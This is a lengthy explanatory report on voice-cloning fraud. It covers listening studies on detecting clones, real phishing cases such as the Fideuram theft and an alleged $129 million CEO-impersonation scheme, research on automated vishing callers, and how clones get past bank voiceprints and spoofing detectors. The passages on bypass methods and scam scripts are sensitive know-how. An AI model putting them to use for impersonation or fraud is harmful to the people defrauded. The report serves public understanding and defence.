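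A deepfake researcher wrote in December 2025 that voice cloning had crossed an "indistinguishable threshold" (Fortune, 2025). Lavan and colleagues' results support this for short, cleaned sentences spoken by strangers. However, listeners still did somewhat better than chance in Barrington and colleagues' study and in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026). Lavan and colleagues collected their data in October 2024, so current clones are probably harder to detect than the ones they tested.

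### Two results that look worse than they are

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 Americans could recognise AI voices in 16 scam openings. Two men recorded eight of the clips, and two ready-made AI voices, neither of them a clone, spoke the other eight. Across all 16 clips, 37.5% of the answers were correct. Some websites misreport this figure as the share of AI-generated scam calls that people recognise.

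Bhatti and colleagues describe 37.5% as worse than chance, but they compared it with the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Their listeners had a third option, "unsure", which counted as wrong. A listener who answered "unsure" a quarter of the time and otherwise guessed would be expected to score 37.5%. A separate analysis in the paper is also consistent with guessing, since it found almost no tendency to label the voices either correctly or the wrong way round. "Human" was the most common answer for six of the eight AI clips, and at least as many listeners chose "AI" as "human" for six of the eight human clips.

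When explaining their judgments, many listeners cited "um", pauses and small stumbles as signs of a human speaker, but the researchers had written the same stumbles into the scripts for the AI voices.

*I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) also reports that listeners detected fully synthetic speech at below-chance rates. The 47 participants marked the parts of each clip that sounded artificial, and the researchers scored each fifth of a second separately. A participant who was certain that a ten-second clip was fake but marked it only once would get credit for only a few of its 50 segments. The low score therefore does not show that participants thought the clips were real. Their ratings of sound quality did differ between real and synthetic speech.

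Erscoi and Kinnunen's more practical finding is that warnings had no overall effect on accuracy. Some participants read that an attacker was targeting a platform's users, while others read that they were evaluating a promising technology. The researchers also used pictures to vary participants' mood and gave some clips labels as assurance of their origin, but neither had an overall effect.

### Longer samples, noise, language and emotion

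More audio should help a cloning system, since five seconds of speech contain only some of a person's sounds and habits. The listening experiments cannot show how much it helps, because each used one amount of audio with one kind of software. Listeners identified as fake 61% of Barrington and colleagues' clones, made from two recorded responses, and between 30% and 42% of Lavan and colleagues', made from four minutes of speech. But they also identified 63% of Gohsen and colleagues' newsreader clones, made from more than an hour of speech per person. Those clones came from an openly available system, and the choice of software probably mattered more than the extra audio.

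The length of the finished clip also affects what listeners notice. In Barrington and colleagues' experiments, listeners were better at telling real clips from synthetic ones when the clips were longer. They were also more likely to hear two longer clips of a speaker, real or cloned, as the same person. A long message could therefore make a clone easier to mistake for the person it imitates but also easier to recognize as synthetic.

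Noise in the sample can end up in the clone, at least in systems like VALL-E that copy the acoustic setting. Gohsen and colleagues removed music and background noise from the newsreaders' videos before training. AIP's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026) reports that listeners in noisy surroundings understood clones made from a few seconds of speech better than human voices. This does not show that the clones still sounded like the right person.

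Most of the evidence on language concerns telling real speech from fake. Gohsen and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of English, German and Mandarin in which accuracy was between 50% and 60%, depending on the language and the listener's country. Native speakers did better in Müller's 2021 game but had no significant advantage in 2026. These studies do not establish whether clones of Mandarin speakers resemble the original voices as closely as clones of English speakers do.

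Research on emotion in cloned voices is just as incomplete. *A barrier or a booster?* (2026) tested how well listeners recognised emotions in cloned Mandarin voices and found that knowing the speaker affected recognition of some emotions but not others. *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (2026), a pilot experiment, found that differences between real and synthetic speech depended on intonation, and suggests that questions may help listeners recognise a speaker. A clone that sounds convincing in a calm statement could therefore be less so when it pleads or asks for help, but this is not a reliable way to detect one.

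### Familiar voices, phone lines and frightened listeners

Most listeners in these experiments were judging strangers, whereas Anna's father has heard her speak for decades. Even when Tang and Groh used public figures, listeners failed to name the speaker in 78% of trials. Knowing Anna's voice could make a clone's mistakes more obvious to her father, but he might also excuse them because he is used to hearing her tired, hoarse or upset.

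In *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information*, listeners sorted expressive recordings by who they thought was speaking. Listeners who did not know the voices typically heard nine people, while those who knew them heard two. Familiar listeners accepted far more variation as belonging to one person. That skill normally helps them, but it could also lead them to accept a clone with slightly wrong intonation.

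Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, gave an animated character the cloned voice of someone the participants knew. In one experiment, 17 students heard their lecturer's cloned voice, and in a second, 65 people heard that of an online creator they followed. Participants in the second experiment often recognised the creator but pointed out differences from the real voice. Only one comment called the familiar clone natural or pleasant, compared with five for a clone of a stranger's voice. The numbers are small, and the character's stiff face may have made everything about it seem artificial.

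Familiarity with a speaker's voice offers some protection at best. In another experiment, reported by Gohsen and colleagues, Barnekow and colleagues cloned a university professor's voice, and listeners who knew the professor correctly recognised the clone only 37% of the time. Kuch and colleagues also cite work by Sharevski and colleagues (2025) on simulated phone scams, in which familiar cloned voices could remain persuasive in emotional situations despite their flaws.

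The experiments by Barrington and colleagues and by Lavan and colleagues also differed from a real call because they used audio files that had not passed through a telephone network. An ordinary phone line removes the highest frequencies and compresses the rest, which can hide flaws in a clone. It also removes details of Anna's real voice that her father could have compared with the clone, and gives him more reason to blame the line for anything odd.

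Gohsen and colleagues came closest to testing a distracted listener. Their 30 participants judged some clips while watching a stream of digits and pressing a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. They were right 66% of the time with this task and 68% without it, which is not a significant difference. When they judged voices over news footage instead, accuracy rose to 75%. But watching for digits is a much milder distraction than hearing a daughter cry that she has been arrested, and no ethics committee would readily approve an experiment that reproduced such a call.

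Participants in real-or-fake experiments know that some of the voices are fake, and often about half are. Almost all phone calls, by contrast, come from real people. If 10 of every 10,000 calls used a cloned voice, someone who judged them as accurately as the players in Müller and Choong's 2026 game would catch seven of the clones and wrongly suspect about 3,600 genuine callers. That many false alarms would be unworkable, so people answering the phone are presumably much less suspicious than people playing a detection game, and will miss more clones.

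## Voice phishing with cloned voices

Voice phishing is fraud by phone call or voice message, and it predates voice cloning. *Florida woman loses $34K in bogus law enforcement phone scam, officials say* (Herbet, 2026) describes a common version that had resurfaced in Florida by July 2026. Callers pretend to be police officers or sheriff's deputies and demand money over an arrest warrant, jury duty or some other court matter. Few people know what their local deputies sound like, so any confident stranger can impersonate one, and a cloned voice helps mainly when the victim knows the person being copied.

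### The parts of a fraudulent call

A fraudster who wants money from Anna's father has to choose him as a target, invent a pretext, pick a channel, speak in some voice, keep him from stopping to think and give him a way to pay. A clone of Anna's voice changes some of these parts much more than others:

| Part | With a stranger's voice | With a clone of Anna's voice |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Anyone who might believe the story | Someone who knows Anna, and only if the fraudster has a recording of her |
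| Pretext | A police officer, bank or technician needs something | Anna herself needs help |
| Channel | Any call or message | The same, but a two-way conversation needs software that works live |
| Voice | Has to suit the role | Seems to prove who is calling |
| Pressure | Threats, deadlines, secrecy | The same, plus a daughter's distress |
| Payment | Bank transfer, cash or cryptocurrency | No change |

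Cloning a voice requires a recording, so people who speak in public, such as company executives, are at more risk. In *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter*, McWalters (2026) writes that attackers clone executives' voices from keynotes, interviews and calls with investors. They then use the clones to call the company's IT help desk and ask staff to unlock an executive's account, seeking access rather than money. McWalters adds that many companies judge help-desk staff by how quickly they finish each call, which adds to the pressure on them.

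The name and number on a phone's screen also seem to identify a caller. In July 2026, a resident of Boone County, Missouri, answered a call that displayed their daughter's name and number. According to *Boone County Sheriff's Office warns residents after AI swatting call* (Patton, 2026), the caller allegedly had the daughter's voice and told the parent she had been kidnapped at gunpoint. Another voice then demanded money. Fraudsters can falsify the displayed number without voice software, and a parent who sees their daughter's name on the screen expects to hear her.

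Switching to a second voice also makes the fraud technically easier. If the supposed daughter speaks for only a few seconds and answers no questions, the fraudster can prepare her words in advance. A person can then conduct the whole negotiation in their own voice.

### Fideuram: a text message and a familiar voice

The largest single theft in 2026 reported to involve a cloned voice was from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo. The newspaper Corriere della Sera first reported the theft in September. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) then gave an account based on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Both banks declined to comment.

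In February 2026, Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. It asked for urgent help with a transaction abroad. According to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), which follows Corriere's report, the message also gave "technical reasons" why the payments had to go through Fideuram's treasury, which answered the obvious question of why Intesa could not pay for its own deal.

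Molesini then received a call from someone who seemed to be the managing partner of the Italian branch of A&O Shearman, a large international law firm, and who confirmed the instruction. Molesini knew this lawyer and recognised his voice, but the real lawyer had nothing to do with the call. Emails that looked like the law firm's followed, with details of the companies and foreign accounts that were to receive the money. On the chairman's instructions, Fideuram's finance director transferred €95 million, mostly to China and Hong Kong.

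The chief executive appeared only in writing, so the fraudsters did not need to clone his voice. They used the cloned voice for the person who confirmed the request. To Molesini, a message from one man he trusted and a call from another could have looked like two independent sources, although the same gang was presumably behind both. As far as the reports show, the finance director never heard a false voice. He had a genuine instruction from his chairman, so deceiving one senior person was enough to get the bank's own staff to carry it out.

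Fideuram soon noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities abroad. Reuters' sources said that roughly €53 million had been recovered and some €36 million was still missing, which leaves €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. il Giornale reports that a Chinese bank blocked and returned "more than" €40 million and that Italian and Portuguese authorities found another €13 million in Portugal. The figures would add up if the Chinese bank had blocked about €46 million, but no report gives that figure. The fraudsters had converted the missing money into cryptocurrency.

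The reports give much more detail about the money than about the voice. Reuters' sources said that the callers used AI to replicate the lawyer. il Giornale writes that the use of AI came to light later but doesn't explain how. Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) attributes the claim of cloning to "the reconstruction" of events. None of the three mentions a recording of the call or an expert who examined one. Milan prosecutors are investigating a foreign national, but Sky TG24 cautions that the name may belong to an invented identity. Either a cloned voice or a skilled human mimic on a phone line could plausibly explain how a stranger sounded like a man Molesini knew.

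An earlier Italian case shows how loosely people use the word "cloned". Fraudsters posing as the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to transfer nearly €1 million, which the authorities later recovered. Reuters says the fraudsters used an AI imitation of the minister's voice. il Giornale lists the case among older swindles and treats the cloned voice at Fideuram as more advanced. Its list also includes €18 million taken from the engineering group Maire Tecnimont, so by its account impostors were already obtaining very large sums with older methods.

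### The alleged $129 million scheme

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, whom police had arrested in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September. Prosecutors allege that the men and others used AI to impersonate chief executives and lawyers and took more than $129 million from companies in the United States and elsewhere. No court has tested these allegations. Extradition requests were still pending when the charges became public, and Sheetrit's lawyers said he was not involved (Kapko, 2026, *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*).

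According to prosecutors, the group targeted thousands of companies between July 2024 and February 2026. It looked for employees, usually in accounting, who could approve large transfers. The employee first received an email about a confidential deal, sent in the chief executive's name through an electronic signature service, and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before learning more. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that the group also arranged phone or video calls on which it allegedly used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The false executive then referred the employee to a supposed lawyer at a major firm, also played by someone in the group, who eventually explained where to send the money.

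Like the Fideuram fraud, this alleged scheme involved impersonating a chief executive and a lawyer, but their roles were different. At Fideuram, the supposed chief executive wrote, and the lawyer's familiar voice removed any doubt. In the American case, the employee would more likely have known the chief executive's voice than the lawyer's. Brinsa, in *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, reports from the indictment that the group generally used the names of real lawyers. An employee who searched online would find the lawyer but would not know what he sounded like, so a person with the right accent could play him without any software.

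Soall allegedly did this, mostly posing as lawyers from the United Kingdom, with the help of a handwritten script headed "Lawyer Call". According to Brinsa, if an employee asked whether any colleague had signed the non-disclosure agreement, the lawyer was to reply that the chief executive had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. If the allegation is true, the script was one of the most important parts of the fraud, because an employee who accepted this answer could no longer check with a colleague without seeming to disobey the boss.

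The charges do not make clear which calls involved AI. Prosecutors allege that the group imitated executives and lawyers, but Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) points out that their press release does not name any products or explain how the imitation worked. That release, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), attributes the fraud to "super intelligence", whereas the indictment, according to Brinsa, refers to artificial intelligence. Nothing in the public account suggests technology more advanced than ordinary voice and video cloning.

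The press release itemises only part of the alleged total. It lists losses for six companies, from about $2.7 million at a bank in Rhode Island to about $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. Bot Mutiny puts the sum of these losses at $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total.

Accounts differ over whether another company, in New York, lost money. Kapko counts it among the victims, with a loss of $2.8 million. Brinsa reads the indictment to mean that an employee there authorised the transfer but the back office stopped it. If so, the impersonation deceived the employee, but the fraud failed because back-office staff who had not been on the call could hold the payment. The indictment does not state what made them suspicious.

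### A daughter in tears

Families lose much smaller sums, but under much greater distress. Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number one morning in May 2026. A man claimed that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. Del Mastro then heard what sounded like her daughter crying, apologising and saying that she loved her, before the voice cut off. Arshad (2026) describes what happened next in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*.

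The man ordered Del Mastro not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her and told her to get dressed and leave the house. She followed his instructions for five hours, wiring $5,400 to Mexico from several places. He finally sent her to a grocery store to collect her daughter. When Del Mastro could not find her there, she phoned her and learned that her daughter had been at work the whole time. A call to the daughter would have ended the fraud at any point, so the caller kept her mother busy and alone.

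The evidence for a clone in this case is that a mother recognised her child's voice. She had known that voice for 37 years, so her judgement deserves some weight. But the voice on the phone was sobbing, she heard it only briefly, and a stranger had just told her whose it would be. Fake kidnapping calls existed before cloning software, and an accomplice who cries convincingly can lead a terrified parent to say the child's name. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati whom Arshad interviewed, has found that people lower their defences when a voice merely resembles that of someone they know. A fraudster may therefore not need an accurate clone, and a victim's certainty is weak evidence that a clone was used.

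Arshad presents the cloning as fact, as do most reports of such calls, but police in Martinez were still investigating in October. How the fraudsters produced the voice may make little practical difference to Del Mastro, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to take down their videos or whether regulators should restrict cloning services.

### The sheriff who was probably a captain

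In October 2026, a resident of Osceola County, Florida, received a voicemail about an arrest warrant that seemed to come from a real member of the sheriff's office. Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, identifies the cloned voice as Sheriff Steve Moser's, but also quotes Sheriff Chris Blackmon, who told a local television station that the scammers had cloned "Steve's" voice and used his picture. The station's report, to which Cole links, refers to a captain. Lindsay (2026), in *AI scammers clone deputies’ voices to demand money from Osceola County residents*, also reports that the criminals copied a real deputy. The voice therefore probably belonged to Captain Moser, who was not the sheriff.

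The officer's rank matters little to the fraud, because most residents would not recognise him whatever his rank. A real officer's name and photograph make the story easier to believe when the victim looks him up. His real voice would make it more convincing only to people who had met him or who compared the voicemail with a video of him. Callers in Florida had been using the same pretext in July. Cole mentions reports that some scammers making similar calls in Georgia and Pennsylvania sounded like local officers. The reports do not explicitly mention cloning, and a similar accent and an official manner could explain the resemblance.

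Blackmon's statement is the main evidence that the voice was a clone. The officer's colleagues would be good judges of whether the message sounded like him, and he could confirm that he had not recorded it. Together, those two facts establish that scammers impersonated him, but not how they did it. Unlike the call to Del Mastro, the voicemail left a recording that somebody could examine, but Cole reports no such examination.

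### What would prove that a caller used a clone

Investigators could start by running a recording of the call through a spoofing detector, which is software that judges whether speech is live and human or artificial, although phone compression can remove some of the traces it looks for. They could also check whether the speech was copied from existing audio. If a sobbing "I'm so sorry" contained a phrase lifted directly from an old video, the fraudster would have replayed real speech instead of cloning the voice.

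Better evidence would come from the fraudster's side. A seized computer might contain the clips used to make the clone and the speech generated with it. A cloning company's records might show who uploaded a recording of the lawyer or the daughter, and when. Police rarely obtain such evidence when the caller is in another country, and none of the reports on Fideuram, Del Mastro or the Osceola voicemail cites any.

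The American prosecution could eventually produce such evidence, but it does not have to. Wire fraud is obtaining money through deception over electronic communications, whatever tool the fraudster uses. A jury could convict all three defendants without deciding whether software or a human impressionist produced an executive's voice.

Ordinary listeners cannot tell by ear whether a caller's voice was cloned or belonged to a human impostor. Tang and Groh's listeners sometimes mistook two similar-sounding people for one, so an impostor with a suitable voice can pass, at least with listeners who do not know the speaker well. Victims may also never suspect a clone that sounded entirely natural. Cloning could therefore be overreported for calls that frightened people and underreported for calls that seemed routine.

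### Callers without a human on the line

The man who deceived Del Mastro spent five hours to get $5,400. Spending that long on a victim limits how many people a gang can call, but software that holds the conversation itself would remove this limit. Such software is a separate development from cloning, since an automated caller can use a ready-made voice that belongs to nobody the victim knows, and a human fraudster can speak through a clone.

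João Figueiredo and colleagues built ViKing, an automated voice phishing caller, for *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024). One program turned the other person's speech into text, a language model wrote the reply and a third program read it aloud. The 240 participants played employees of an invented company and held invented confidential information, which ViKing was designed to obtain. Some received no warning, and the others received warnings that differed in how explicit they were. Overall, 52% disclosed sensitive information, including 77% of those without a warning and 33% of those with the most explicit one.

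Warnings helped ViKing's participants, but in the experiment by Erscoi and Kinnunen, telling people about an attacker did not help them hear which speech was artificial. ViKing's participants had an easier task because they only had to decide whether a caller should have the information, not whether the voice was real. A warning can help with that decision even if the voice sounds perfect.

The percentages do not carry over to real fraud. Participants lost nothing by giving away an invented password, and some may have thought that being helpful was part of the role, which could have raised the percentages. But they also knew they were in a study, so they may have been more attentive than many real employees are on the phone. The experiment had no group that spoke to a human fraudster, so it cannot show whether the software was more or less persuasive than a person. It also did not test a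 familiar voice.

*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) tested whether software could talk a victim through a scam and also carry out the steps on a website, such as logging in with the victim's details and moving money. The software succeeded in 36% of attempts overall. A researcher played the victim and cooperated throughout, so the failures came from the software, which misheard details or failed to navigate the website. The success rate therefore measures technical ability and does not show how many people would have complied.

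Both experiments used the language models of 2024, which were much less capable than those of late 2026. Better models reduce the kind of technical failures that Fang and colleagues recorded. The disclosure rates in the ViKing study are harder to update because they depend on people as well as software. A more fluent caller should persuade more people, but many have now heard far more about AI fraud than they had in 2024.

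### What the fraud statistics count

*AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) reports that the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints referring to AI in 2025, with losses of over $893 million. These complaints cover any use of AI, including written messages and fake video endorsements, though articles about voice cloning often cite such totals. Investment scams account for more than $632 million, or about 71% of the losses, which leaves roughly $261 million for everything else. Family-emergency calls and executive impersonation would mostly fall in that remainder, along with many frauds that involved no speech.

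The FBI's number also depends on whether victims mention AI in their complaints. Some won't realize that a voice was cloned, and others may mistake a human impostor for AI. Many victims never complain to the FBI at all. A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, estimated that 15 million American adults lost money to scams in 2025. Of the scams that people reported in the survey, 12% involved AI or a deepfake. If that share applied equally to those who lost money, 1.8 million people would have lost money to such scams, about 80 times the FBI's count of complaints.

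That calculation is very rough, because one person can report several scams and the survey also relied on people's own beliefs about AI. Still, the gap is too large for the FBI figure to serve as an estimate of how common AI fraud is. Neither source separates cloned voices from other uses of AI, so neither can show what share of AI fraud involves cloned calls.

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, publishes an annual report on the computer break-ins it investigates. McWalters cites the 2026 edition for the finding that voice phishing accounted for 23% of cloud-related security incidents. The figure does not describe all security incidents, and it reflects only the organisations that Mandiant worked with, which are not a cross-section of all companies.

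McWalters's article is about AI voice clones, but the figure covers all voice phishing, and he does not say what share of it involves clones. Many of these calls probably do not need one. A help-desk employee at a large company may never have spoken to the person who has supposedly lost a password, so a stranger's voice will do. A clone is useful when the caller poses as an executive whom the whole company has heard speak, as in the case that opens McWalters's article.

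Perhaps the most quoted figure on voice phishing is a 442% rise between the first and second halves of 2024, reported in the *2025 Global Threat Report* by the security company CrowdStrike. This means CrowdStrike saw more than five times as many cases in the second half. The percentage alone does not show whether the increase started from ten cases or a thousand, and a few busy gangs can make a large difference over six months.

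CrowdStrike's 442% increase covers all the voice phishing it observed, whether the voice was human or synthetic. The campaigns it described included callers who posed as IT support and talked employees into giving them remote access to a computer. Some websites misquote the figure as the growth in cloned-voice fraud, probably because CrowdStrike's announcement attributed the increase to AI-driven phishing and impersonation. The count cannot confirm that explanation. The comparison was about two years old by the end of 2026.

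## Cloned voices against automated voice verification

When someone phones a bank as Anna, software may decide whether the caller is really her. A fraudster with a clone of her voice then has to get past a similarity threshold and perhaps a spoofing detector. The fraudster doesn't need a convincing story at that stage, and one wouldn't help, because the software does not check whether the request makes sense.

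### Enrolling a voice and checking a call

Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint* describes a typical procedure. The agency pays welfare benefits through Centrelink. A caller enters her customer number, accepts the offer of a voiceprint and says "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times. An employee confirms her identity and completes the enrolment. On later calls she enters her number and repeats the sentence, and the software compares her voice with the stored voiceprint. If the two match, she does not need a PIN or the answers to security questions.

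British banks do much the same. Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* needs at least three strong recordings of the phrase "My voice is my password", and HSBC's *Voice ID* has customers say the same phrase up to five times.

A fixed phrase lets the software compare the same sounds on every call, which helps when it has only a few seconds of speech. But these phrases are on public websites, so a fraudster knows what a clone has to say. The alternative is to check the voice while the caller talks freely, which means a fraudster has to keep up a live conversation in the customer's voice. Biometric Update's *Voice biometrics improving Australian Taxation Office call center service* reports that the tax office used both methods in 2017, with a fixed phrase in its app and natural conversation in its call centre.

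A matching voiceprint shows only that the speech resembles Anna's. Many systems therefore also run the audio through a spoofing detector, which checks for synthetic or replayed speech regardless of whose voice it is. The bank needs both checks because a good clone can pass the voiceprint comparison, and a stranger speaking in their own voice can pass the detector. Services Australia tells callers that its system can recognise impostors and recordings, but gives no error rates.

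### Where false speech enters

The oldest attack is to replay a recording. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the 1990s, when researchers got past early systems with recorded speech. If a system checks a fixed phrase, one good recording of Anna saying it could be enough to fool the system. Lloyds Bank promises never to phone customers and ask them to repeat their phrase, presumably for this reason.

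With cloning, a fraudster doesn't need a recording of Anna saying the phrase. Text-to-speech software can produce the phrase in her voice from a sample of her saying something else, and voice conversion lets the fraudster speak as Anna in a live conversation. A fraudster who passes the initial identity check as Anna can instead enrol their own voice, without needing a clone.

Fraudsters can play false speech into a phone's microphone or feed it digitally into the call. Playing it aloud adds the sound of the loudspeaker and the room. EchoFake is a collection of real and fake speech that researchers played through loudspeakers and re-recorded. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper from a company that sells a detector, reports that detectors that had not trained on this material had equal error rates (EERs) between 38% and 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. These results cast doubt on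 Kamel and colleagues' expectation that the added sound makes some traces of synthesis easier to detect.

### Why a stricter threshold does not keep clones out

In the earlier example of Anna's five calls, a threshold of 0.65 accepted four of them and rejected all five other people. Suppose a clone of her voice scores 0.72. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would stop it, but would also reject two of Anna's five calls. A better clone scoring 0.80 would still be accepted.

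Operators usually set the threshold for accepting a voice by comparing recordings of different people, for example to allow one false match in 10,000. That rate applies to strangers speaking in their own voices. A clone is built to reproduce the features that distinguish the enrolled speaker from those strangers, so its score falls in the same range as the scores of the speaker's own recordings.

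In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often cloned voices pass automated speaker verification. They trained three openly available cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers, then tested the clones against a verification system with its threshold set for one false match in 10,000. Clones from the two text-to-speech systems passed 56% and 83% of the time, and those from the voice conversion system 43%. The clones' average similarity to the real speakers ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, while two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. A threshold high enough to stop most of the best clones would therefore also lock out many customers.

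Hong and colleagues' experiment does not fully support their claim that clones made from very small samples can easily bypass commercial systems. They tested a standard research design that they trained themselves, and the 20 minutes of speech they used is far more than a voicemail greeting contains. The results explain why thresholds fail, but a bank's own software could let through more or fewer clones.

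Better speaker recognition helps against poor imitations. *To what extent can ASV systems naturally defend against spoofing attacks?* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight generations of verification software, none of it designed to detect fakes, on 29 kinds of synthetic or converted speech. The equal error rate (EER) for telling real customers from fakes fell from 36.7% with the oldest software to 11.2% with the newest. When the impostors were other real people, the newest software had an EER of only 0.6%. All 29 kinds of fake came from collections made in 2015 and 2019, and the newer kinds fooled the software more often. Speech stitched together from fragments of real recordings was the hardest to reject, presumably because every fragment is in the right voice.

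### Early attacks on working systems

In 2023 Joseph Cox, a journalist at Vice, used a cloned voice to break into his own Lloyds account. Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* reports that he uploaded five minutes of his speech to a commercial cloning service. After some adjustments to make it sound more natural, the clone gave him access to his balances and a list of recent transactions. The Wall Street Journal reported a similar test that year. Both journalists knew their own account details. A fraudster would have had to obtain these, since Lloyds asks callers to enter them before it asks for the spoken phrase.

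Also in 2023, the computer scientists Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner attacked both the voice comparison and the spoofing detector, using signal processing to disguise the fake speech. Kamel and colleagues report that the attack needed no knowledge of a system's inner workings and still worked when the audio was played aloud, but was less effective against a detector built on a large pretrained speech model. In 2025, Kamel and others published a different attack that passed both checks in 82% of attempts. Lossy compression, which phone networks apply to speech, weakens this attack.

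These tests showed that cloned speech could defeat the systems of the time, including one at a large bank. Detectors and cloning software have both changed since, so the results don't establish a success rate for late 2026. Banks could measure that rate on their own systems, but Kamel and colleagues found that banks rarely publish their audits.

### How a spoofing detector learns

Developers train a spoofing detector on thousands of clips labelled real or fake. The detector is a neural network that scores a few seconds of sound, and training adjusts it until real clips score high and fake ones low. Developers don't specify which features it should use, so it may learn to detect an unnatural detail that all synthetic speech shares, or only the traces of the particular generators in its training data.

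ASVspoof, a long-running series of research competitions, tests this by using different generators for training and for the final evaluation. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth edition, which drew 54 participants. The training set held 18,797 real clips from volunteers' audiobook readings and 163,560 fakes made with eight methods. The evaluation used fakes made with 16 other methods, many of which their makers had tuned to fool stand-in systems for speaker verification and spoof detection, as a determined criminal might.

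The organisers' speaker verification system had an equal error rate (EER) of about 5% when the impostors were real people and did far worse against the fakes. Two well-known detectors with good results in earlier editions had EERs of 29% and 36%. The best team restricted to the supplied data reached 8.6%, and the best team allowed to use outside data and large pretrained speech models reached 2.6%.

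That last result also shows that an EER can overstate how well a detector would work in practice. Researchers calculate it knowing which recordings are fake, whereas a bank has to set its threshold before it knows which calls are fake. At the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance, the winning detector would have accepted every fake, because all its scores lay on the "real" side. Rescaling the scores would fix this, but the rules did not require teams to do so.

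Error rates also vary widely between attacks, and a fraudster can choose the one that is hardest to detect. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an overall EER of 3.6% on the same evaluation for its system, which combines speaker verification with spoof detection. The EER ranged from 0.5% on the easiest attack to 7.7% on the hardest.

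### New generators, phone lines and noise

Hong and colleagues trained a detector on their three cloning systems. It had an EER of 0.83% on new speakers cloned by the same systems, but 24.8% on speech from eight other systems. The second test had only 326 clips, so that figure is uncertain. Changing the system seems to have mattered more than changing the language, since the detector was trained on Mandarin but had EERs of only 3.5% and 4.6% on two English collections.

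Müller and Choong tested a detector on the fakes from their listening game. Its accuracy was 94.5% overall, above 99% for four of the ten families of generators, and 83.7% for systems built on a language model, such as VALL-E. Such systems dominate openly available cloning software, so the detector was least accurate on some of the fakes most likely to occur in practice.

Compression on phone lines can erase the traces a detector relies on and add traces of its own. Many cloning systems produce sound with an audio codec, so genuine speech that has passed through a codec can resemble a fake. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that two codecs at low data rates mainly made it harder to recognize genuine speech. A bank whose detector had this weakness would wrongly suspect real customers more often.

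*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) gives error rates for a detector before and after ordinary audio compression. The table sets them beside Hong and colleagues' results:

| Change in conditions | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Generators missing from the training data (Hong and colleagues) | 0.83% | 24.84% |
| Background noise, detector trained on clean speech (Hong and colleagues) | 0.83% | 16.24% |
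| Background noise, detector also trained on altered, noisy speech (Hong and colleagues) | 0.53% | 2.55% |
| Compression to 12 kilobits per second, 2019 benchmark (*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*) | 0.34% | 7.97% |
| The same compression, clips from the internet (*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*) | 8.28% | 25.13% |

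Noise looks like the easiest of these problems to solve, because developers can add it to their training data. The same seems to hold for phone compression. The 2026 system tested on ASVspoof 5 had EERs between 2.9% and 4.5% across all the codecs, a much narrower range than across attacks. New voice generators look harder to handle, because developers cannot train on them before they are released.

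Detectors do worse on fakes collected outside the laboratory. Deepfake-Eval-2024 gathered audio that had circulated in 2024, and *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* cites its finding that openly available detectors lost about 48% of their AUROC. A perfect AUROC is 1 and guessing gives 0.5, so even a detector that started at 1 would end up close to guessing. The best of eight commercial detectors was right 89% of the time. On another collection, of social media clips in 14 languages, eleven academic detectors had EERs between 40% and 50%.

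Live calls are also difficult because most detectors analyse a finished file, whereas a bank wants an answer while the caller is still talking. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) describes real-time detection as little studied.

### How good are the detectors on sale?

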